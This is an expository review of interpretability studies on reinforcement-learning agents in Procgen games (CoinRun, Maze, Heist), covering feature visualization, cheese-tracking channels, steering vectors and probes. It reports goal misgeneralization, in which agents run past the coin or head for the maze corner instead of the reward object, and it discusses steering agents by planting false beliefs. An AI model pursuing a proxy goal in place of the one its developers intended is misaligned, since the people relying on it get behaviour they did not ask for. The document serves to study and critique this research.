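All the agents mastered their training levels, so differences in skill on those levels don't explain the differences in interpretability. The average share of features rated interpretable rises from 20% at 100 levels to about 84% at 100,000, with a dip to about 13% at 300. The dip is probably noise, since the two researchers disagreed widely about one of the agents trained on 100 levels: one rated 52.5% of its features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Without the higher figure, the average at 100 levels would be about 9% and there would be no dip.

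Generalization can improve without features becoming easier to interpret. As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, success on unseen levels improved by 11 points while the ratings stayed low. The agents trained on 3,000 levels completed 90% of unseen levels, but the raters could make sense of only about a third of their features.

Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because agents trained on few levels had smoother value curves. They also acknowledge that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which biases the result towards that trend. They describe the ratings as subjective and noisy, the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven.

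The rating rule also makes it hard to separate an unreadable feature from an unfamiliar one. The researchers found that an agent trained on 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised the number of steps left. Its features focused on background objects. By the rating rule these features don't make sense, because the background has nothing to do with the game. But if the agent was using background objects as landmarks to tell how far along it was, the features were unfamiliar but readable, and someone who worked out their use could predict what the agent would do when the background changed.

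### Running past the coin

The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to the wall, even across 100,000 levels, so an agent that runs to the end earns the same reward as one that runs to the coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) distinguished these two behaviors by moving the coin in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of their paper on goal misgeneralization.

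An agent was trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and then tested with the coin in random reachable places. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies. It touched the coin if the coin was in its way, but otherwise generally ran past it to the end of the level.

Success rates alone can hide this failure, because an agent that runs the length of a level will often bump into the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on a method for correcting it, trained a standard agent in the same way and found that the agent still got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper points out that the small gap could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any interest in coins.

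Agents learn to collect the coin more reliably when its position varies even a little during training. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent ran past it far less often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and then spread the coin over the last fifth of each training level. The resulting agent could collect coins anywhere in the level, even far outside the range it had trained on. These results fit the idea behind the diversity hypothesis, although neither experiment measured whether the features became more readable.

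### The coin detector and the coin

These results count against taking the coin detector as a sign that the agent was pursuing coins. Koch's group also tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, which has a clearly labelled coin detector, on levels where the coin had been moved. It ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, just as their own agent had.

They then looked for the cause in that network's features. On the new levels, the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. When they repeated the factorization on frames with displaced coins, coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins regardless of context. They called this result inconclusive. In one complete run through a level, the value may have risen slightly when the coin appeared, but it rose far more when the end wall came into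 view.

A commenter who replied to their post agreed about the behaviour but found several problems with this analysis. Hilton's network had trained on the original CoinRun, which draws the agent's speed in the corner of the frame, while the test used the Procgen version, which doesn't, so the frames were unfamiliar for a reason unrelated to the coin. The researchers had also used the new levels both to choose the recipes and to measure their attribution. The old coin detector might still have had an effect, but one too small for the factorization to select it. If its attribution had really fallen, the detector might have responded less, or the later layers might have given its signal less weight.

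The commenter's last point applies to dataset examples in general, since they show only the most extreme cases. A channel that responds weakly to coins and strongly to a coin beside something else can therefore look like a coin detector. Similarly, the top examples for the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" recipe all contain buzzsaws, although it often responds to platforms without any.

In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues replaced the search through features with cleaner tests of their own agent. The agent's network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value. Over 950 frames from different stages of levels, the critic's value estimate was much higher near the end than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to assign high value to the end of the level.

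The actor had learned something different from the critic. The researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there, or turned back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through it. The actor is best summarised as "move right" and the critic as "be at the wall", rather than "get the coin". An agent that has gone through a wall is in a situation it never met in training, so unfamiliar input could partly explain its behaviour there, although the behaviour was consistent across all 114 cases.

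The actor and critic in this agent share their convolutional layers, yet the actor moves toward something other than what the critic values. This is a reason to be careful with Hilton's method, which labelled features mainly by their effect on the value. The coin detector may well contribute to the value on ordinary levels, as the attribution shows, but have little effect on the agent's actions.

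The buzzsaw label has better support than the coin label. When Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw detector, the agent ran into buzzsaws. They did not run the same test on the coin detector. The agent also does not follow the coin when the coin moves, although the label suggests that it would. "Coin" may accurately describe what the channel responds to on normal levels, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

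### What actors and critics represent

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment that varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000, either in CoinRun or in another game. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later work, but it measures what information an agent's features carry, not whether a person can interpret them.

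They compared agents whose actor and critic share their early layers, as in CoinRun, with agents that have a separate network for each. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between activations and training levels is zero if the activations look the same on every level, and highest if you can always tell the level from the activations. For PPO on the 16 Procgen games, separating the networks changed the information in each by the following amounts, relative to the shared network.

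| What the features carry information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The future return | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two frames | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames follow one another | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features became more specific to particular levels and the actor's less so. This is because the right move at the edge of a pit is the same on every level, but the value of being there depends on the rest of the level. Garcin and colleagues give the example of a robot that inspects parts on an assembly line. It can choose an action based only on whether the current part is defective, but predicting its return also requires the number of parts left.

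The actor's features held more information about future return even though the actor was not trained to predict it. Garcin and colleagues traced most of this increase to the data the agent collected. The critic supplies the baseline for the actor's training, which pushes the agent towards situations whose frames contain more information about value. The actor's features retained a similar fraction of that information with shared layers (about 89%) and without them (about 90%).

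They also give a formula that shows why the number of levels matters so much. It limits the generalization gap, the difference between an agent's average return on its training levels and on all levels:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z_A;L)}$$

Here |L| is the number of training levels, I(Z_A; L) is the mutual information between the actor's features and the identity of the level, and D is twice the largest possible value. If finishing a level is worth 1, then D is 2. With 100 levels, the mutual information is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, so the gap is at most about 0.61. With 100,000 levels, the gap is at most about 0.03, even if the features identify every level perfectly. If we treat the success rates of Hilton's agents as returns, the actual gaps were about 0.37 and 0.002.

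The mathematics supports the first step of the diversity hypothesis, that training on many levels leaves less room for overfitting, but it doesn't cover the second step, that features which generalize are ones a person can interpret. Hilton and colleagues used value attribution to find object detectors in layers shared by the actor and the critic. The findings also suggest testing an agent with separate actor and critic networks, which could help settle where the interpretable features come from. If the critic's features tend to be more specific to each level, such an agent might have interpretable object detectors in its actor and landmarks or step counters in its critic, even when both train on the same levels.

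## The maze agent: channels that track the cheese

Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun, also has a maze game. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a randomly generated maze and has to reach a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on mazes with the cheese always near the top-right corner, then tested them with the cheese anywhere. Like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, these agents sometimes travelled competently to the top-right corner instead of the cheese. The error is easier to study here because in many mazes the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a single square, where the mouse has to take one or the other.

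In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues analyzed one of these agents. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, three times as many layers as the CoinRun network that Hilton's group studied. It was trained with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes, where the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. The agent has no memory. It sees the whole maze as a 64×64-pixel image, so it doesn't have to search for the cheese, and at each step it moves in one of four directions or stays put.

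### Cheese or corner

When the cheese lies outside the region where it was placed during training, the agent goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. Occasionally it settles in a dead end instead. Mini and colleagues tried to predict the choice from the maze's layout. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the training region and the maze had a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to each place.

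They used logistic regression, which predicts the odds of an outcome from a weighted sum:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3$$

Here p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance between those two squares. All three fitted weights are negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is greater. The formula correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", which is a little over a third fewer errors. No formula could predict every outcome, because the agent draws each move at random from its action probabilities.

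The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most, and without it accuracy drops to 75.9%. In one maze, the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner. In another, it won't detour two squares for cheese further from the corner.

The mouse is more likely to go for cheese that is close in a straight line, even if the path to it is long. Cheese just behind a wall, for example, may be two squares away in the picture but twenty steps away on foot. This is surprising because only the number of steps would affect the choice of an agent that maximised discounted reward. The effect remains when the regression controls for path length, in effect comparing mazes where the cheese is the same number of steps away. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness itself triggers the pursuit. One plausible reason is that each convolutional layer passes information only a short way across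 the image, so nearby cheese can affect the activations around the mouse in earlier layers than distant cheese can.

The evidence for straight-line distance to the cheese is weaker than for the other two factors. It is strongly correlated with path length to the cheese (0.886), and dropping it lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Mini and colleagues report that its weight never changed sign across 2,000 random splits of the data. However, its weight is positive (0.523) in their table for a regression on six variables and negative (−0.516) in the regression on three. They also fitted the formula to 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes. The weights for path length and distance to the corner were negative in all 13, but the weight for straight-line distance was zero in three and positive in one.

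Mini and colleagues interpret the predictability of the choice as a sign that the agent has several goals, which become active in different situations. In training, the cheese could be on any open square of the region, so going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward and can't be all that the agent learned. A sister network trained with the cheese always on the top-right square did learn something that simple, and never goes out of its way for cheese. Still, the regression shows only that the choice isn't random. It would fit equally well if the network scored all destinations in a single way, with cheese counting for less the further it is from the corner.

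### Eleven channels out of 128

Mini and colleagues looked for the cheese goal in the activations about halfway through the network, after eight convolutional layers, where there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells, or 32,768 activations. Grietzer looked through the channels with a tool that redrew them whenever he edited the maze. Channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere, and when he moved the cheese to the left, the positive patch moved left too. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less likely to go to the cheese and had no other visible effect on its behaviour.

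The researchers inspected the remaining channels and found eleven that track the cheese. The cheese's location is a familiar concept, but its representation is entangled in the sense that many units carry the same information. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found no such dedicated channels in an agent that pursues several kinds of object.

A channel that follows the cheese could also carry other information, such as the position of nearby walls. Resampling can test for this by replacing the eleven channels' activations with those from a second maze with different walls. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should behave as if the cheese had moved there.

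Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference supports the label, but the 11% shows that the label is incomplete, because the channels also affect behaviour in some way unrelated to the cheese's position. Moving the real cheese would not change the best action in every maze either. Unless we know how often it would, it's hard to say whether 40% is a lot, and the test can't show how much of the network's information about the cheese is in these channels.

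A second test gave less favourable results. For 30 mazes, the researchers measured how much the swap changed the action probabilities, averaged over all open squares, and repeated the swap with eleven other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

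The position of the cheese makes a difference only for the cheese channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But even when the cheese is in the same place, replacing these channels changes behaviour more than replacing random channels does. If they carried only the cheese's position, replacing them would change nothing in this case. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate, and suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the actions. The average also covers many corridor squares where the mouse has no real choice, so it can hide large changes at the few squares where it does.

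### Steering the mouse with one activation

If later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false peak in it should draw the mouse to a place with no cheese. Suppose the target is in the 20th column and the 6th row from the top of the 25-by-25 game grid. Each cell of the channel covers about 1.6 squares in each direction, so the matching cell is in the 13th column and the 4th row. At every step, the researcher runs the first half of the network on the real image, sets that cell to +5.5, leaves the other 32,767 activations unchanged, and runs the second half to compute the move.

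With this edit, the mouse often goes to the area around the target and ignores the real cheese. Mini and colleagues chose the edit's value of 5.5 by trying different values on a single maze. It is roughly nine times the value that real cheese produces in this channel, which is only about 0.6.

The edit works best for targets close to the path between the start and the top-right corner. For targets far from that path, the mouse often goes to the corner instead, much as it does when the real cheese is far away. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed, without having measured it, that editing all eleven channels would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

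To measure the effect of such edits, the researchers used a normalised path probability. If the direct path from the start to a target takes t steps, and the policy gives the correct action at step i a probability of πᵢ, the score is

$$P = \left(\pi_1\,\pi_2\cdots\pi_t\right)^{1/t}$$

The score is a kind of average probability per step, which allows a fair comparison between near and far targets. In 13-by-13 mazes with the real cheese removed, the score averaged over all open squares was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all eleven channels by setting one cell in each to +1.0.

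An unedited agent could get a respectable score for a square it hardly ever visits, because the scores are not success rates. If the mouse has a 0.95 probability of taking the right action at nine steps of a ten-step path, but only a 0.1 probability of turning the right way at the one junction, the score is 0.76, although the chance of walking the whole path without a mistake is about 6%. The unedited agent's scores are therefore an important baseline, but Mini and colleagues show them only as a heat map, with the highest scores around the path from start to corner, and give no average. They also show that editing seven of the channels raised the score at every distance from that path, so the edits clearly have an effect, but its size can't be judged from 0.647 alone.

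Placing the real cheese on the target square had a stronger effect than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other, unidentified circuits for finding cheese. Such circuits are likely, given how mild the effect of zeroing channel 55 was, but the comparison with real cheese doesn't prove they exist. A single raised cell only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces, so later layers may respond to it less strongly even if they get all their information about the cheese from these eleven channels.

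### The cheese vector

The researchers had found another way to change the agent's behaviour before they knew about channel 55. They placed the mouse at the start of a maze, recorded all 32,768 activations with the cheese and then without it, and subtracted the second set from the first to get the cheese vector for that maze. In a network with two activations, readings of (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it would give a cheese vector of (1, 1).

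They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step of the run. At the starting square, this restores the activations of a maze with no cheese. Once the mouse moves, the activations change, so the subtraction is no longer guaranteed to do this. Even so, in 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse usually headed for the corner. Adding random numbers of similar size made its movements incoherent, so the effect isn't just due to disturbing the network.

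Adding the cheese vector, instead of subtracting it, does not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. A vector from one maze also works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position. Neither result fits the idea that the vector measures a general appetite for cheese. Grietzer proposed instead that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location. Adding it would then have little effect, because the network already detects the cheese. In some mazes, subtracting the vector leads to the same behaviour as removing the cheese, but in at least one maze it does not.

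A reader of the post version of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* argued that if the vector were computed from the image's pixels, subtracting it would erase the cheese from the picture, so the mouse would be expected to ignore it. The reader expected the same to hold in later layers as long as the network is mainly decoding the image, but predicted that subtracting the vector would stop working at the layer where the agent starts to plan its moves.

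### The top-right vector

Turner, who supervised the project, wanted to know whether other vectors could steer the agent as the cheese vector had. Grietzer had noticed that the agent is more strongly drawn to the corner when the maze has an open path to the extreme top right. Turner opened such a path in a maze, recorded the activations with the mouse at the start, and subtracted the activations recorded in the original maze. When he added the resulting vector at later steps, the mouse tended to reach the corner, even in mazes where it had previously stopped in a dead end below the corner.

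Subtracting the top-right vector does not make the mouse avoid the corner, just as adding the cheese vector doesn't make it seek cheese. Turner writes that he doesn't know why. The top-right vector often has no effect in small mazes, and one taken from a small maze can send the mouse to the middle of a larger one. In one maze, the mouse still moved sensibly with the vector at five times its normal strength, but at twenty times it became much more likely to go down or left. The top-right vector can be combined with the cheese vector to make the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

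Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the top-right corner and that adding the top-right vector raises this priority. But the two mazes used to compute the vector have different walls, so it may instead encode that a path to the corner is open. That would explain why subtracting the vector has no effect in a maze without such a path. It would also mean that the vector, like the cheese vector, changes what the network represents about the maze.

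Turner also tried the cheese vector on the sister networks, and it worked on nearly all of those that go out of their way for cheese. The result was ambiguous for the network trained with a 2×2 region, which rarely does so.

### Belief or motivation

Mini and colleagues describe the cheese channels as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of the original post asked why they didn't call this the agent's belief about where the cheese is. If a friend wrongly tells you that your keys are in the kitchen, you will go there because your belief about the keys has changed, though you want them as much as before. A false peak in channel 55 may likewise change the mouse's belief about where the cheese is without changing its desire for the cheese.

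One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target, normally the cheese. He argued that any motivation in a network must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivations, so a signal for the cheese's position can be a component of one. Another researcher gave a more empirical reason, which was that several channels encode the cheese's position but seem to trigger pursuit under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 has an effect only in certain parts of the maze.

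The reader agreed that motivation must reduce to simple operations, but thought the distinction would matter for controlling more capable agents. An agent that makes complicated plans might respond to a false belief in many ways, so whoever planted the belief couldn't reliably predict what it would do. Changing the agent's values would control it more dependably. The researcher accepted this, but said he was less interested in this kind of control than in how training produces motivations.

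Some of this disagreement is about words, but the experiments mostly favour the reader. When the researchers resampled the channels from mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right, as if it had registered distant cheese and not pursued it. This suggests that the channels supply a position, while another part of the network determines whether the mouse goes there. It also fits the finding that adding the cheese vector didn't increase cheese-seeking. The main complication is that the +5.5 edit was unnaturally strong, and a mere record of position shouldn't need to be. The stronger activation might make the mouse more likely to pursue the target, but it might also just outweigh the other ten channels, which still mark the real cheese.

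For a clearer test, researchers could leave the position signal intact and look for an edit elsewhere that makes the mouse pursue or ignore cheese it has already located. They could also look for cheese channels in the sister network that never detours to reach cheese. If that network has them, a channel can track the cheese without being part of any motivation to reach it.

### From position to movement

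The mouse can't walk straight at the cheese, so the network has to turn the cheese's position into a direction through the maze. Mini and colleagues did not trace how the rest of the network uses the cheese channels. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examined the last convolutional layer of the same agent. It compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Rotating both produced eight mazes in total. The activations of channel 121 added up to more than 35 in the two mazes where the way to the cheese led up, and to about 10 or less in the other six.

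Channel 73 does the same for moves to the right. The author collected cases where the mouse was on a decision square and channel 73 was highly active. The mouse went right in 98% of these cases, both when the cheese was in its training region and when it was elsewhere. Right was always the way to the cheese when the cheese was in its training region. When the cheese was elsewhere, right was the way to the cheese in only 33% of cases and to the corner in 65%. The author cautions that decision squares tend to be nearer to the cheese when it is in its training region, which exaggerates the contrast.

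"Go right" is therefore a better label for channel 73 than "the cheese is to the right". Both labels make the same predictions on the training mazes, but only the first still works when the cheese moves. The author also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the mouse rarely needs to go up. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before. In 15.7% of the mazes it found the cheese only with the channel zeroed, and in 3.5% only with the channel intact. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but not why it becomes active on the way to the corner, where the error begins. The channel is also one of many. In the maze used to find it, the mouse still went to the cheese after the author zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important there.

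A simple habit of going up and right would explain some of these results, but Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found evidence against it. In a maze without cheese, the agent went up with a probability of more than 80%, but in another maze, where going left brought it closer to its goal, it went left with a probability of 96%. They also considered whether the agent might go to the corner first and then to the cheese. When they placed it in the corner, however, it moved toward the cheese with a probability of less than 10%. Each of these tests used a single maze.

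Trim and Grayston then tried to work forward through the network from the image. They treated each position in a layer as a point with one coordinate per channel and grouped similar points into clusters. In the first layer, no single channel clearly picked out the mouse or the cheese, but all 64 channels together distinguished both from the walls and paths. Each type of corner split into exactly four clusters, perhaps because a kernel three cells wide can overlap a corner in four ways. In the second layer, the mouse's cluster had begun to spread along the corridors. They speculate that the network may be starting to fill the maze outwards from the mouse, a standard way to find a path, but they describe the concepts in this layer as fuzzy. The method failed in the layer that contains channel 55, where one clustering algorithm put almost every position into a single group and left the rest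 in groups of one.

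## The Heist agent: several goals in the same channels

The maze agent had only one object to find. Heist, another Procgen game set in mazes, can have four: a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem. The gem sits behind up to three coloured locks, and each lock opens only with the key of its colour. The agent has to open the locks in order, blue before green, according to *EnvGen* (2024), a paper on generating training levels with language models. The game gives a reward only for the gem, so the keys are useful only for reaching it.

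A master's student at the University of Cape Town, working under Jonathan Shock, studied how such an agent chooses its next target. The post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises the thesis. The student is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the funding site Manifund describes a degree under Shock on the interpretability of reinforcement learning models but doesn't mention Heist. The post dates from November 2025 or later, because it contains a picture made with Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that Google released that month.

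### An agent that fetches keys it doesn't need

The network has the five-layer design that Hilton's group used for CoinRun. It trained with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels, because this small network never learned to play well when trained on a fixed set of a few hundred. By the end it earned an average reward of 9.99, where the gem is worth 10. Heist is not an easy game for PPO. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023), an ordinary PPO agent scored 29.6, while one trained with the paper's own method scored 71.0. According to the same paper, the wall and background colours change between levels, so an agent has to recognise a blue key against many backgrounds.

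These are conditions in which the diversity hypothesis would lead one to expect readable object detectors, perhaps a channel for each key.

The first experiment tested whether the agent picks its targets efficiently. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, the agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. In training, a blue key always came with a blue lock, so fetching the key first was never a disadvantage. The behaviour resembles a mild case of goal misgeneralization, since the agent can still collect the gem afterwards and loses only a little discounted reward.

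### One channel, four levels of activation

To see how the network distinguishes its targets, the author put the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At every step of one run, the author made four versions of the frame that differed only in that object, ran the network on all four, and averaged each channel's activations across all positions in its map.

The channels that varied most between objects were active in all four versions, but at different levels. For example, a channel's average might go from −3 to −2 to −4 during the walk to a blue key, and from −2 to −1 to −3 with a green key in the same place, which is the same curve one unit higher. The correlation between the curves for different objects averaged 0.956 in layer 3a and 0.931 in layer 4a, the last two convolutional layers. The author concludes that the network encodes the target's identity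 in how strongly a channel responds, not in which channel responds.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The four frames differ only in one small object, and the agent's movement changes every map in much the same way in all four. That alone would produce parallel curves in most channels, even if a few channels were dedicated to single keys. The gaps between the curves are more informative, but they may arise because the keys differ mainly in colour, and a general key detector would respond slightly more to some colours than to others. Because the maze contains only one object, the test also can't show whether a channel tracks what the agent sees or what it is pursuing.

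The sharing also doesn't hold throughout the network. In the first layer, individual channels detected one kind of object with more than 90% accuracy: five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. The claim about shared channels applies to what later layers do with these specialised detectors.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the level of activation determines the target, then raising or lowering it should change where the agent goes. The author tested this in the cross-shaped maze with a very blunt edit, which adds the same constant c to every cell (i, j) of every channel k in a layer:

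$$a'_k(i,j) = a_k(i,j) + c$$

When c was zero, the agent went for the blue key first in 93% of runs. With c = +4.8 in layer 4a, it went for the green key first in 94%. Negative constants made it go for the red key first more often, up to 52% of runs at c = −5.8. At extreme values of c, the agent more often collected nothing, but it could mostly still navigate the maze. Steering with vectors, as in the cheese experiments, gave much less precise control.

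A single number can redirect the agent without wrecking its navigation. The author admits that it is difficult to know in advance which values will lead to which target, so the edit gives control over the agent without making the layer interpretable. In layer 2a, constants as small as 0.3 were enough. The agent went for the red key most often there at +0.30, in 75% of runs, whereas in layer 4a it took a negative constant to send it to the red key. At +0.40 in layer 2a, the agent went for the gem in 12.2% of runs. The best result for the gem, 50%, came from editing the first layer, while edits to layer 4a never got above 3%.

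The author suggests that the red key is hard to select because it is always the last key in training, so the agent has learned most strongly not to go for it first. This explanation fits layer 4a better than layer 2a, where the red key reached 75%.

### Regions still to be visited

The author then followed the activations through complete episodes, which suggested an explanation. In the channels that varied most, the average activation rose sharply each time the agent collected an object. In channel 18 of layer 4a, it rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. In the activation maps, strongly negative patches followed the corridors in parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the patch around that object rose to nearly zero, which raised the average. The author calls this spatial gating.

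This would explain why adding a constant works. Early in an episode many regions are negative, so raising every activation makes the layer look as it does later, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. If the episode included all three keys, this channel's rise of 11.8 comes to about 3.9 per key, not far from the constant of 4.8 that sent the agent to the green key. By the same logic, larger constants should have sent the agent to the red key and then the gem, but the red key needed a negative constant in this layer. The author is uncertain why and suggests there may be some kind of wraparound.

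For a more direct test, the author set the activations in chosen regions of the map to zero at every step. The maze did not change, so the agent could still walk anywhere. When three arms of the cross were set to zero, the agent went to the fourth in 100% of trials. It still avoided the edited regions when the author shuffled the objects between the arms. By removing channels from the edit one at a time, the author found 13 of the layer's 32 channels that were enough to produce this result. Leaving out one of them could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

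This is the strongest experiment in the thesis, because these channels take the value zero in ordinary play. It also helps to settle what the negative patches mean. The author describes them both as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing future goals until the agent completes the earlier ones. If the patches suppressed goals, setting them to zero should have drawn the agent to those places. It stayed away, as we would expect if a negative patch means there is still something to collect there and zero means there is nothing.

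However, the agent would also avoid those arms if the edit just hid the objects in them. Setting a whole region to zero removes everything these channels carry about it, including any signal that a key is there. An agent that could detect only one object would go to that one, wherever the author had shuffled it. Grietzer explained the cheese vector this way, and the explanation requires no special gating mechanism. One could test between the two explanations by writing a negative patch into an empty arm and seeing whether the agent goes there.

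The negative values are also puzzling because a convolutional layer normally sets negative totals to zero before passing them on. The readings must therefore come from before that step, unless this network lacks it. If the step is there, the next layer receives zero whether the reading was −12.6 or −0.8, so setting a negative cell to zero changes nothing. The edit would then have to work by removing positive values in the same regions, and the negative patches would be a by-product. Adding a constant would still have an effect because it would lift some cells above zero.

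### Target first, direction later

The author also trained linear probes on four of the five convolutional layers and on the dense layers that follow. One set predicted which object was the current target, and another predicted which way the agent should move.

| Layer | Current target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
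| First dense layer | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second dense layer | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Output layer | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The author interprets this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the goal and the dense layers work out how to reach it. The target figures fit this account well, but the direction figures fit it less well because direction accuracy is already within four points of its peak in layer 3a.

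The high accuracy for the target is also easy to explain, because the order of collection is fixed and a key leaves the maze when the agent picks it up. A probe can therefore predict the current target from which keys remain. The 99.3% accuracy shows that layer 3a contains this information, but not that the network stores its goal separately.

The probes in the output layer probably failed for a technical reason. The author says that both kinds of information collapse there as the network compresses them into action probabilities and a value. But the agent's moves come from those probabilities and it almost always finishes the level, so the direction has to be readable from them. The result for layer 1a is also odd, because a linear probe on the whole layer has access to all its specialised channels, yet it did no better than guessing. The task was slightly different, since the probe had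 to identify the current target and not just detect an object. Even so, overfitting seems at least as likely as the author's explanation that the signals have not yet been combined.

### What the sparse autoencoders could show

A channel that responds to four objects might be polysemantic. If so, the author expected sparse autoencoders to split it into separate features, based on work on language models. The author trained five autoencoders for each of layers 3a and 4a, with four times as many features as the layer has channels, or 128 features for 32 channels. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the agent performed at 102% of its original level with layer 3a and 99.6% with layer 4a.

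The autoencoder's features did not separate the targets. In a maze with all four objects at the ends of different arms, the author set one cell of a single channel to various values and recorded where the agent went. Different ranges of values led the agent to different objects. In the same test on the autoencoder's features, individual features also led it to several objects at different strengths. The author infers that this sharing is a property of the network itself and not a result of polysemantic channels.

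The conclusion may be right, but this result doesn't establish it. An autoencoder with 128 features can reconstruct 32 channels exactly without finding any new structure. It can use one feature for each channel's positive values and another for its negative values, leaving 64 features unused. The features in use would behave like the original channels because each would be half of one. Training penalises total feature activity, which discourages this solution if the penalty is strong enough, but near-perfect reconstruction can't show whether it was. The number of features active at once would be the useful figure. Training five autoencoders per layer guards against an unlucky random start, but not against a penalty that is too weak in all five.

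If the network really does encode the targets by level, a well-trained autoencoder would keep them together too, because a single feature that varies in strength is the simplest description. So the same result would appear whether the sharing is genuine or the autoencoder merely copied the layer. These autoencoders also process each cell of the map separately, so they can't represent a pattern that extends along a corridor, which is the kind of pattern the gating account is about.

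Another weakness of the single-cell tests is that most of the successful edits used values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The channels and the autoencoder features therefore resemble each other mainly in how the network reacts to values that rarely occur in play. The author acknowledges this and gives more weight to the experiments that set regions to zero.

Even if the sharing is genuine, "polysemantic" may be the wrong word for it, because the four objects are related, each being the next thing to fetch at some point. A channel that responds to all of them may represent the single concept of a target, with some information about its colour mixed in. The representation is still entangled, because finding out which key the agent is after requires measuring the channel's level, not just checking whether it is active.

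### Why this agent differs from the maze agent

The maze agent had eleven channels that tracked the cheese, although *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* describes its goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The Cape Town author suggests that networks with one goal may represent their targets differently from networks with several. But the maze agent's network is also larger, so it has more room for dedicated channels.

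CoinRun is a better comparison because its network has the same five-layer design. That network had nearly separate channels for coins, buzzsaws and enemies, so having several kinds of object is not enough to make a small network share its channels. One possible reason for the difference is that the CoinRun agent must respond to coins and buzzsaws in opposite ways, while the Heist agent responds to every key in the same way, by collecting it when its turn comes.

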